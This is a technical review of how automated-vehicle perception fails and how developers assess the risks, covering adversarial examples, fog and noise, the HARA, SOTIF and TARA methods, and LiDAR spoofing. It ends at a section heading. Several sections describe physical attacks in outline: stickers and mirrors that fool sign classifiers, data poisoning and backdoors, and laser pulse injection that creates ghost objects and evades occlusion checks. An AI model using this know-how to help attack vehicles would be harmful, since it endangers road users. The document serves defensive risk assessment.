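# Robustness threats to automated driving perception and where in development to counter them

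## How automated vehicles perceive the road and how that fails

An automated vehicle can do some or all of the driving without a person at the controls. To steer and brake, it relies on its perception system, the sensors and models that turn raw measurements into a list of surrounding objects, signs, lanes and free space. Most of these models are neural networks, which engineers train on large sets of labelled examples. They can work very well on roads that resemble the examples, but they can fail when fog, dirt or an unfamiliar street changes the input, or when someone changes it on purpose.

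Robustness is how well a model maintains its performance when its inputs change, by accident or by design. Two largely separate research communities study it. One works on distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those on the road. The other works on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to make a model err, often in ways a person would ignore.

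### From the sensor to the brake

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides perception into sensing, data processing, inference and output, after which planning and control take over.

Perception starts with sensors. Cameras record images. LiDAR units time laser pulses to measure the distance to surfaces and produce a 3D point cloud. Radar measures range and speed with radio waves, and it works well in darkness and bad weather but gives a coarse picture. Manufacturers combine these sensors very differently. By Gupta and Passerone's count, Waymo's sixth-generation robotaxi carries 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars, and Baidu's RT6 carries 12 cameras, 8 LiDAR units and 6 radars, while Tesla relies on 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no LiDAR.

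The taxi's computer then filters the measurements, aligns them in time and space and, in some designs, merges them into one estimate of the scene (sensor fusion). During inference, a detector marks a region of the camera image as a sign, and a classifier labels it "stop" with a confidence score. A localisation module places the sign on the road ahead. A tracker links the detection to those in earlier images, so that the system keeps the sign even if the detector misses it in one image. The output is a list entry with the label "stop sign", its position and the confidence score. The planner uses the list to compute a path that ends at the stop line, and the controller converts the path into brake commands.

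At 50 km/h the taxi covers about 14 metres a second and needs about 32 metres to stop with gentle braking at 3 m/s². If the detector first picks up the sign at 60 metres and the camera delivers ten images a second, the system has about two seconds, or twenty images, to identify it as a stop sign before the taxi must brake.

Errors can enter at any step in this chain. Low sun can wash out the image, a knock can misalign a camera, the classifier can assign the wrong label, and the tracker can drop a correct one. Extra sensors help less with the sign than with a pedestrian, because LiDAR and radar can detect the sign but reading it depends mainly on the camera. However, a wrong output in three of the twenty images may not affect the stop. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, call this the gap between the AI component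 and the system, and criticize many attack studies for measuring only the component.

### Automation levels and the operational design domain

The danger of a missed sign depends on whether a person is also watching the road. The engineering standards body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full) in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives itself under set conditions, and the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system does not need a person to take over, because it can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself if something goes wrong. A Level 5 system does the same, with no limit on where or when it can drive.

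The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, or ODD: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself. A robotaxi's ODD might cover certain districts of one city, below a certain speed, in any weather short of heavy snow. The driverless taxi in the example is a Level 4 vehicle. Inside its ODD, nobody on board will notice that it has missed the sign, so the perception system has to be right throughout the ODD, and the developers have to know the ODD's limits.

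### Three ways to measure error

Training adjusts a model *f* to reduce its loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), a number that grows with the gap between the model's output for an input *x* and the correct answer *y*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, each of the averages below is an error rate.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the distribution *p* from which the training data came:

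$$R_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

If *p* consists of dry daytime streets and the taxi drives in fog, the relevant figure is the average loss on a different distribution *q*:

$$R_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

The notation of *p* and *q* follows Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. To describe an attacker, the formula has to let someone pick the most damaging change *δ* from a set of allowed changes Δ(*x*), separately for every input. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write it this way:

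$$R_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

A model's robustness depends on which changes Δ includes. In most laboratory work, Δ contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount *ε*, often 8/255 of the brightness range. An attacker beside a road can instead use almost any pattern that fits on the sign.

If the allowed changes to an image include no change, the worst-case loss is at least as high as the average loss on the training distribution. But it can be higher or lower than the loss under distribution shift. Fog alters every pixel by far more than 8/255, so a model could have a low worst-case loss over the small changes tested in the laboratory and still fail in fog.

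The three figures also differ in how easily a team can obtain them. A sample of labelled images gives a fair estimate of either average. Finding the exact worst case requires a search over all allowed changes, which Ford and colleagues note is computationally intractable, so in practice researchers run strong attack programs and count the failures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack may exist.

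### How small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a model simple enough to work through by hand to explain why a change too small to notice can have an effect.

Suppose a model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total passes a threshold. Every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Each input runs from 0 to 1 and may change by at most 0.01, which is two or three brightness steps of an ordinary 8-bit image. An attacker who knows the weights lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. All 10,000 contributions now push the score the same way, and it falls by

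10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0.

If the direction of each change is random instead, every contribution is still 0.0001 in size, but the positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. If the stop sign's score was 0.5 above its threshold, the deliberately chosen changes would push it below, whereas random noise would have to fall fifty standard deviations from its mean to do the same.

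The factor of 100 between the two results is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with resolution. With a million inputs of equal weight, it would be 1,000. This is one reason a camera model can pass a long test with random sensor noise and still fail against a pattern with a tiny amplitude.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, behave linearly enough near a given input for the same trick to work. Their attack computes how the loss responds to each pixel (the gradient) and moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss. With *ε* at a quarter of the brightness range, one such step made a network misclassify 89.4% of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training on images with random noise of the same size barely helped (error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two variants). Adversarial training, which uses attacked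 images as training data, reduced the error rate to 17.9% in a somewhat larger network.

The linear account is incomplete, however. It assumes that an image and its altered copy lie within one region where the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the two lie in different regions, with more bends along the attack direction than along random ones. The example therefore explains how many small effects can accumulate, but it does not describe what a deep network computes. It also does not cover a sticker that changes a few hundred pixels completely, or explain why a network comes to depend on such faint patterns.

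### What natural and adversarial errors have in common

Ford and colleagues argue that errors in random noise and adversarial errors are two views of one set of mistakes. For a linear model the link is exact. If noise with standard deviation *σ* in every pixel causes errors at a rate *μ*, the nearest error lies at a distance of

*d* = −*σ* Φ⁻¹(*μ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With *σ* = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image (a small colour photograph from a standard test collection), a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. A model that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an error more than twenty times closer than the noise itself.

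They then measured both quantities on real networks, using CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of ImageNet. Most images fell near the line that the linear formula predicts. Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attacks, and adversarial training improved accuracy in noise. Several published defences that had already failed under stronger attacks also did not improve accuracy in noise, so a noise test is an easy first check on any claim of robustness. These results all concern classifiers of single photographs, so the numbers should not be applied to a driving stack.

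Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person could see it. Some of these patterns are non-robust features, which are useful on average but so faint that a small change can reverse them. To show that such features carry information, the researchers altered each training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. The new data set looks mislabelled throughout to a person, but a fresh network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the normal data and 10% for guessing.

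The experiment tested only deliberate changes. Bad weather may well disturb the same fragile features, but *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes the behaviour of robust and non-robust features under fog or blur as poorly understood.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates attacks that exploit predictive features of the data from those that exploit "adversarial bugs", blind spots peculiar to one trained copy of a model. The researchers compared each attacked network with four others of identical design, trained from different random starting points. Very small perturbations often exploited bugs, while larger ones mostly manipulated features that all the copies had learned. Ordinary cropping, rotation and colour changes undid about 86% of attacks designed not to carry over to other copies, whereas attacks made in the usual way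 kept their effect about 95% of the time.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism inside the network that can make it vulnerable to attack. A network often represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the internal directions that represent them overlap, and changing the network's activity along one direction also changes it along others. In small constructed networks, the best attack predicted from this geometry closely matched the attack found by search (cosine similarity above 0.92, where 1 means identical direction). The paper claims that such overlap is enough to cause vulnerability, but not that it is the only cause.

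Salvatore and colleagues explain vulnerability to attacks geometrically. They sampled the images that a network assigns to a class with at least 90% confidence and estimated how many dimensions that set fills. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, it filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural photographs of a class span roughly 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly the whole space, every picture of a truck lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions resisted attacks better, as the theory predicts, but even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than natural photographs span. The evidence from real networks is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a toy model.

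### Where one kind of robustness fails to bring the other

For someone who builds vehicles, the most useful result in Ford and colleagues' paper may be the exception to its thesis. Adversarial training improved accuracy under noise and blur but reduced it under other corruptions. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary one. Similarly, training an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise raised its accuracy in that noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Its average accuracy over the corruptions tested rose, so a team that looked only at the average would have shipped a model that was worse in fog.

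A plausible reason is that the changes differ in kind. *Suppress and Diversify* contrasts the fine, meaningless noise of a typical attack with fog and blur, which alter the structure of the whole image. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also argues that a limit on pixel changes cannot capture natural variation. It proposes replacing *x* + *δ* in the worst-case formula with *G*(*x*, *δ*), a learned model that produces realistic variants of a scene. The worst case is then the most damaging variant that *G* can generate.

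Ordinary test errors and adversarial errors can also occur on different kinds of images. On a controlled image task with nearly unlimited training data, Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found ordinary test errors near the true border between classes, where people also struggle. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, including on easy images. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could really produce eliminated 90% of the adversarial errors. More ordinary training data should therefore reduce test errors far more than adversarial errors.

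Whether adversarial training harms performance under distribution shift seems to depend on its strength. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that it can cause harm, but identifies counterexamples when the allowed perturbations are small. Developers cannot settle this from theory, so they have to test the model that will go into the vehicle separately for fog, night, noise and attack.

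### When a failure becomes a vulnerability

Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read it as 80. Ordinary sunlight on a sign may expose the same weakness in the model, but a mirror lets a person cause the error deliberately, repeat it, and choose where it happens.

A developer can estimate the frequency of a natural failure from test mileage and weigh it against the failure's severity. But an attacker who controls the conditions can wait for the junction where a missed stop sign is most dangerous, so the rarity of those conditions in normal traffic offers no protection. Gupta and Passerone observe that physical attacks require no access to the vehicle's internal systems and that cheap objects can reproduce them across vehicles and locations. They rate a printed pattern aimed at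 a camera as requiring little attacker capability, and interference with LiDAR or radar as requiring more.

Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly, as in the linear example. In a black-box attack, those internals are hidden. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, sort black-box attacks by what the attacker can observe. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence values, while decision-based attacks use only its final label. Transfer attacks need neither, because the attacker designs the altered input on a substitute model and relies on it to work on the target.

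Keeping a model secret is a weak defence because attacks built on one model can also work on others. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this transfer to the data, since models that learn from similar images pick up similar fragile features. In Stevinson and colleagues' constructed networks, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal geometry converged. By contrast, attacks on what Crawford and colleagues call bugs, the quirks of a single model, usually fail on other models. A roadside attacker has to cope with changing distances and angles and probably lacks the exact network, so shared features are likely to be the more serious concern, although these experiments did not test that on a road.

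It is still sensible for developers to assume in testing that attackers have white-box access to the model, because vehicles are already on sale and on the street. An attacker who extracts a model from one vehicle can use it to attack the rest of the fleet.

### What can go wrong at each stage of development

Gupta and Passerone trace attacks to three points of entry: the data, the model and the live input. Accidental failures enter by the same doors, and most of them open long before the taxi meets its stop sign. In the order in which a team meets them:

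1. Defining the task and rating the risks: the team overlooks a road condition or a type of attacker, and nobody designs or tests for it.
2. Choosing sensors: the same weather, or the same false signal, degrades several sensors at once.
3. Combining sensors and planning the response: one corrupted stream spreads into the shared estimate, or the planner acts on a doubtful detection as if it were certain.
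4. Collecting data: the recordings hold too few foggy nights, worn signs or unusual road users.
5. Protecting data and borrowed models: an outsider tampers with images or labels (data poisoning), or plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.
6. Training: the model comes to depend on fragile features, or a remedy for attacks makes it worse in fog.
7. Testing: weak attacks find no errors, and the team takes that for robustness.
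8. Preparing the model for the vehicle's computer: compression alters the model's behaviour after the tests are over.
9. Monitoring vehicles in service: streets, signs and sensors change, and performance declines before anyone notices.
10. Assembling the evidence for approval: the evidence describes a different software version, or a narrower set of conditions, from the one on the road.

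## Defining the vehicle's task and rating the risks

Before choosing sensors or training networks, the development team defines what the vehicle has to do and identifies what could go wrong. It assesses the risks with three methods, each from a different standard. Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), from ISO 26262, covers harm from malfunctions. The analysis of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), from ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that performs inadequately even though nothing is broken. Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), from ISO/SAE 21434, covers harm from attackers.

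A taxi that drives through a stop sign could fall under any of the three analyses, because the cause might be a faulty memory chip, low sun or a sticker. All three begin with a description of the function, its boundaries and its operating conditions. For the taxi, part of that description might read "recognise stop signs throughout the ODD and stop at the line". If the description leaves out temporary signs at roadworks, the risk ratings will probably leave them out too.

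### HARA: harm from malfunctions

VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German automotive industry association, breaks a HARA into steps. After defining the system under analysis (the "item"), the team lists malfunctions that could become dangerous, taking account of the surroundings, the driver and other road users. It then rates each hazardous event on three scales:

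- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (on almost every trip). It rates how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone. As the consultancy Kugler Maag stresses, it does not rate how often the malfunction itself occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (easily controlled) to C3 (hard or impossible to control). It rates whether the people in danger can still avoid injury. Usually that means the driver, but a pedestrian might also jump clear.

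Together the ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. ISO 26262 lists the combinations in a table, but when every rating is at least 1, adding them gives the same result. An S + E + C total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

For each hazard, the team writes a safety goal, such as "the taxi must not enter a stop-controlled junction without stopping", and assigns the ASIL to it. The goal describes the required behaviour without prescribing a technical solution. VDA rates the effort of a HARA as low compared with other methods, since it needs no detailed software architecture and usually fits in a table.

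The ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check the parts that serve the goal. For random hardware failures, ISO 26262 suggests a target rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour at ASIL D and below 10⁻⁷ per hour at ASIL B. The standard does not specify how accurate a neural network has to be. A detector can miss signs in fog even when the ASIL D hardware it runs on has no faults.

### SOTIF: harm without a fault

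SOTIF analysis deals with the detector that misses signs in fog. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) describes the chain of events that SOTIF analysis examines, in which a triggering condition combines with a functional insufficiency to cause hazardous behaviour. In the taxi's case, the triggering condition is low sun behind the sign, the insufficiency is a classifier trained on few such images, and the hazardous behaviour is that the taxi does not stop.

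VDA gives six steps. The team defines the intended function, searches for scenarios in which a correctly working system could still act unsafely, and assesses the possible harm. It then chooses countermeasures, validates them under realistic conditions and repeats the analysis as it learns of new scenarios. Countermeasures include redundant sensors, plausibility checks and a narrower ODD. For example, the taxi could check its map for a stop sign at the junction, or the operator could keep it off certain streets at sunrise.

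A SOTIF analysis produces a list of scenarios with measures for each, a validation plan and a documented judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable. It does not produce an ASIL, and VDA recommends it even for functions that a HARA has not classified as safety-critical. It also takes far more work than a HARA, because the team has to find dangerous situations that arise without any component failing. ISO 21448 therefore separates known hazardous scenarios, which engineers can fix one at a time, from unknown ones, which they can only try to uncover through testing and driving.

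### TARA: harm from attackers

A TARA starts from assets, the things worth protecting. For perception, an asset might be the integrity of the object list sent to the planner. The team describes what would happen if someone compromised the asset (the damage scenario), how an attacker could cause this (the threat scenario) and the steps it would take (the attack path).

The risk then depends on impact and attack feasibility. Impact is the damage to road users' safety, finances, operations and privacy, and attack feasibility is how easily someone could carry out the attack. One method in ISO/SAE 21434 rates an attack as more feasible the less time, expertise, knowledge of the system, opportunity and equipment the attacker would need.

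The team then decides how to treat each risk. It can avoid the risk by dropping the function, reduce it by technical means, transfer it (for instance, to an insurer), or accept it. If the team chooses to reduce the risk, it writes a cybersecurity goal, which serves much the same purpose as a safety goal in a HARA.

### Rating the missed stop sign

Suppose the driverless taxi fails to stop at a junction with crossing traffic. At 50 km/h a side impact can kill, so severity is S3. Nobody on board is watching the road, and a crossing driver would have little time to react, so controllability is C3. In a city, the taxi meets such junctions on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The sum is 10, which gives ASIL D. For a Level 2 car, the team might expect most drivers to brake in time and rate controllability C2, which would reduce the sum to 9 and the result to ASIL C.

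Suppose the team narrows the entry to the taxi approaching a stop sign with low sun directly behind the sign. ISO 26262 rates a situation E2 if it takes up less than 1% of operating time. For a private car that runs 400 hours a year, which Kugler Maag describes as a common assumption, that means less than four hours a year. The sum falls to 8 and the result to ASIL B, although the crash would be just as bad and no easier to avoid.

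The narrow entry mixes the cause of the error with the situation in which it does harm. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the ASIL drops without good reason, and a careful assessor would merge the entry with the general one. Even so, the low number for low sun has a factual basis, because the taxi drives into low sun only some of the time.

The exposure rating is misleading for stickers. Very few stop signs carry a pattern designed to deceive a classifier, so such a sign could also receive E2 or less. But once someone has put a sticker on a sign, every taxi that passes will encounter it. If the fleet passes that junction 300 times a day and the sticker stays up for three days, that makes 900 encounters at a place the attacker chose for its traffic. Averaged over all the fleet's driving hours, this exposure would still look negligible.

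In a TARA, the team instead asks how hard it would be to create the situation. The sign is unguarded on a public street, so opportunity is easy. Designing a pattern that works from a moving vehicle takes expertise, but the attacker may not need the taxi's own network, because such patterns can transfer between models. A medium feasibility rating therefore seems reasonable, and because the impact could be fatal, the threat would rank high. The rarity of altered signs in normal traffic does not affect this ranking.

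Attack feasibility does not predict how many people will want to attack a taxi's perception, so a team cannot convert it into an accident rate and add it to the failure rates behind an ASIL. Feasibility can also change suddenly. If a researcher publishes a program that generates working patterns, someone with a printer but no expertise may be able to carry out an attack that used to require an expert.

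The same difficulty affects proposals to make HARA more quantitative. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues) proposes tailoring HARA for automated driving by deriving its safety goals from a numerical norm for acceptable risk. This suits faults and weather, whose frequencies a developer can estimate, but attacks have no stable frequency when the attacker adapts to the defences.

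### A joint workflow for neural networks

The three methods either predate the wide use of neural networks in vehicles or treat these networks only in general terms. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines HARA and TARA in one workflow for assessing the networks' weaknesses. It assumes a vehicle of Level 3 or above, with separate modules for perception, planning and control.

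The workflow has six steps. The team first defines the item once for both the safety and security analyses. In the paper, the item is a network that takes camera images and passes detected objects or a labelled image to the planner. Second, the team examines how each weakness could degrade the function and which assets that would affect. Third, it identifies safety hazards and security threat scenarios. In the fourth and fifth steps, it assesses and classifies the risks, using severity, exposure and controllability for hazards, and impact and feasibility for threats. Finally, it sets safety goals and decides how to treat each threat.

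Pavlitska and colleagues apply the workflow to five limitations from an earlier taxonomy by Sämann and colleagues. A network may fail to generalise beyond its training data. It may need more computing power than a vehicle can spare (lack of efficiency). Its decisions may be impossible to trace (lack of explainability). It may report with high confidence things that cannot exist, such as a pedestrian floating in the air (lack of plausibility). Finally, altered inputs may mislead it (lack of robustness). These are their ratings for the attacker's side:

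| Limitation | Threat scenario | Attack feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Unfamiliar object makes the model fail | Medium: rare input | High | Augmented training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Generalisation | Shift in the data causes missed detections | Medium: rare input | High | Uncertainty estimates, retraining |
| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception | Medium: hard to exploit | Medium | Faster model, better scheduling |
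| Efficiency | Late outputs affect planning | Low: internal issue | Low | Acceptance with monitoring |
| Explainability | Untraceable, stealthy misclassification | Medium: traceability gap | Medium | Explanation tools, logging |
| Plausibility | Inconsistent object causes wrong decisions | Low: detectable if monitored | Medium | Plausibility constraints |
| Robustness | Crafted object in the scene corrupts sensor data | Medium: physical access | High | Robust training, detection |
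| Robustness | Manipulated images enter the training data | High: easy injection | High | Monitoring of data integrity |
| Robustness | Sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium: physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker could use them to mislead the planner without triggering the usual safety responses. Lack of explainability makes validation harder and helps an attacker go unnoticed, though it does not directly cause a crash. Generalisation and robustness are concerns in both the safety and security analyses.

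Some of the reasons in the table are questionable. It rates unfamiliar objects medium because they are a "rare input", but rarity in normal traffic concerns exposure. In one of the paper's scenarios, the attacker deliberately places such an object in front of the vehicle, which may take little effort. "Detectable if monitored" applies only if the team has built a monitor, which it may not have done yet. The HARA rates implausible outputs C2 because a driver might regain control, but it rates adversarial inputs C3 because a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on. Both should be C3 for a driverless taxi.

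The workflow also has no separate SOTIF analysis. Pavlitska and colleagues chose HARA and TARA because the main automotive standards require them and give them an explicit structure. But a network that misses an unfamiliar object is usually working as designed, and under ISO 26262 that is not a malfunction. A team that adopts the workflow would still need ISO 21448 to search for the conditions that trigger such errors. (A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles.)

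Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their analysis, which is that they set the risk levels by their own judgment, without checking them against incident data or a panel of experts. The analysis also covers only camera perception. The table is therefore better used as a starting list of threats than as a source of ratings to copy.

### How other assessments rate the same threats

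In 2021 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on AI in autonomous driving that described attack scenarios and included an illustrative attack on a traffic sign recognition system. Later work has tried to rank the threats. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Ghosh and colleagues applied TARA to vehicle perception in 2023 and included attacks on traffic signs.

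*A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) covers more ground than the work of Pavlitska and colleagues but is not a complete TARA. It reviews over 170 papers on adversarial examples, backdoors, privacy breaches and model copying, in functions from perception to control. It also introduces qualitative measures for the exposure and severity of each attack. "Exposure" here means the system's exposure to an attack, so a team should not enter it in the E column of a HARA.

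Grosse and Alahi's main conclusion is that security evaluations should be more realistic and that research should better balance the sensors, learning methods and attacks it covers. The areas they say need more research include tests of whole systems, transfer and attacks during training. The "high" feasibility rating for poisoning in the joint workflow is therefore less certain than it looks, because poisoning is one of the less-studied attacks and its feasibility depends heavily on how a company collects its data.

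*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), a study from the University of California, Irvine, ranks physical attacks by how likely someone is to use them in practice. Printed images, patches and camouflage stickers come top. An accompanying policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024), ranks a flat printed picture of a road object, such as a pedestrian, highest of eight attack types. An attacker can make one without knowing anything about the network, which probably helps to explain the ranking. This also suggests that a TARA limited to mathematically optimised patterns would miss an easier attack.

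Numerical scores can give a false impression of precision. *Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, a method that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Poisoning the decision model scores 3.8, while impersonating a sensor scores 3. The two threats differ only in their scores for affected users (4 against 1), presumably because a poisoned model would reach many vehicles, and discoverability (4 against 3). In the same table, stealing sensor information and tampering with messages receive the same score on all five scales, including damage, although only tampering can directly make a vehicle brake or swerve.

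*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a 2024 paper, grades how concrete the evidence for a threat is on four levels, from theoretical research unrelated to driving to a vulnerability that someone has exploited in practice. Recording this grade alongside the feasibility score would let a reviewer distinguish an attack that looks easy in theory from one that has already happened.

### How the analysis goes wrong

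A team can rate only the threats it has listed. VDA names unidentified interfaces and operating conditions as reasons existing analyses miss risks. In *Threat Modeling for Autonomous Driving*, Ma, a cybersecurity engineer at the self-driving truck developer PlusAI, describes a hypothetical channel through which programs inside an automated vehicle exchange messages without checking who sent them. An attacker who reached it could feed false data to perception, planning and control. In his example, the TARA does not mention the channel because it lies two levels of detail below the architecture diagrams the team used for its analysis.

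A reviewer who checks such a TARA against the diagrams will find it complete, since every component in them has an entry. Ma proposes that security engineers read the code and probe the running system before they finalise the list of threats. His case is hypothetical, and he writes for a company with an interest in the subject, so it does not show how common such gaps are. It does show how a team can follow every step of ISO/SAE 21434 and still overlook a way for attackers to get in.

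How the work is organised can create similar gaps. Ma describes security teams that work like outside consultants, with design documents and developer interviews but no access to the code. *Safety and Security in Automated Driving*, a post by the threat-modelling consultancy Shostack + Friends, describes strong safety cultures that generally do not consider cybersecurity.

Ma gives the example of a watchdog, a component that stops the vehicle when it detects an anomaly. The stop is a protective measure, but an attacker who knows which anomaly triggers it can use it to halt the vehicle on demand. A safety analysis that considers only random faults would count the watchdog as a benefit and overlook this attack, while a security analysis that considers only intrusions from outside might not examine the watchdog at all.

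*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) tried analysing safety and security together on an experimental vehicle. It used HAZOP, in which a team goes through a system part by part and uses guidewords such as "late" or "missing" to ask what each deviation would cause. The project added security guidewords and had safety and security specialists work in the same team. For the stop sign, such a team would consider a missing detection both as an accident and as something a person might cause deliberately.

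Risk analyses become outdated. VDA advises updating the HARA when the system concept changes or someone identifies a new hazard, and repeating the SOTIF analysis for learning systems and new uses. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, ENISA and the Joint Research Centre recommended in their 2021 report regularly assessing the security of AI components throughout their lifetime and continuously assessing risks using intelligence on new threats.

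A model update affects the three analyses differently, which makes the need for a review easy to overlook. The HARA may remain correct as written, because the severity of a missed stop sign does not depend on which network missed it. The SOTIF analysis may need revision, since an update meant as an improvement could add a new triggering condition. In the experiments by Ford and colleagues, for example, training with noise made a network better in noise but worse in fog. The TARA can change as well, because the new network may resist old patterns but be vulnerable to different ones. A move to a new city or a higher speed limit can also alter exposure and severity, even if the model stays the same.

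The update process also belongs among the assets. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), through which EU member states coordinate on cybersecurity, warns that a supplier under government or military pressure could use normal over-the-air updates to change how an automated driving system works, bypassing many of the controls that type approval requires. Connected Automated Driving's *NIS Cooperation Group* (2026), a summary of the group's assessment, reports 107 risks in total and 14 top risks. Pavlitska and colleagues list the model update and training pipeline as an asset but exclude it because the limitations of neural networks do not affect it directly. A team that uses their workflow should include it.

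## Choosing sensors that are hard to deceive

The threats in the risk analysis affect the choice of sensors, because some attacks corrupt the measurement before any neural network receives it. If a LiDAR never records the echo from a pedestrian, better training cannot bring the pedestrian back. LiDAR, stereo cameras, ordinary cameras and radar each depend on a physical assumption about the incoming signal. An attacker who can break that assumption may not need to know anything about the network behind the sensor. (Printed patches that mislead the model are a different problem, which developers address mainly in training.)

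### LiDAR: distance from echo time

A LiDAR converts the delay *t* between a laser pulse and its echo into a distance:

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

Here *c* is the speed of light, and the division by two accounts for the trip out and back. The echo from an object 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes the measured distance by 1.5 metres.

A time-of-flight lidar calculates distance from the time light takes to return, assuming that the light is the sensor's own echo. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) points out that a basic receiver cannot check this, so any light that arrives while the receiver is active can count as an echo. An attacker with a laser can inject points that form a ghost object, or displace a real object's points until the detector no longer finds it.

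The first injection attack, in 2015, sent a LiDAR's own pulses back to it, so the false object could never appear closer than the attacker's device. To place it closer, the attacker has to predict when the LiDAR will fire and send a pulse before the LiDAR's own pulse arrives. Researchers first did this in 2017 with about 10 false points, and later with about 200. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) raised the number to more than 6,000 on an older sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. A car just ahead normally produces about 2,000 points.

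When attackers could inject only a few hundred points into a LiDAR scan, software had a good chance of detecting the fake object. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) proposed an occlusion check called CARLO. A real car blocks the laser, so if beams seem to pass through a detected car and hit the road behind it, the car is probably fake.

Later attacks weakened this defence. Duke University's *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Vehicles* describes the frustum attack, which keeps the false points consistent with the camera image, and reports that it evaded CARLO and two other checks. A complete ghost car drawn with Sato and colleagues' dense patterns can also hide the road behind it, because each false point replaces the true reading along one beam. Sato's team warns that defences may fail if they assume attackers cannot draw a convincing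 object.

### What timing randomisation and fingerprinting changed

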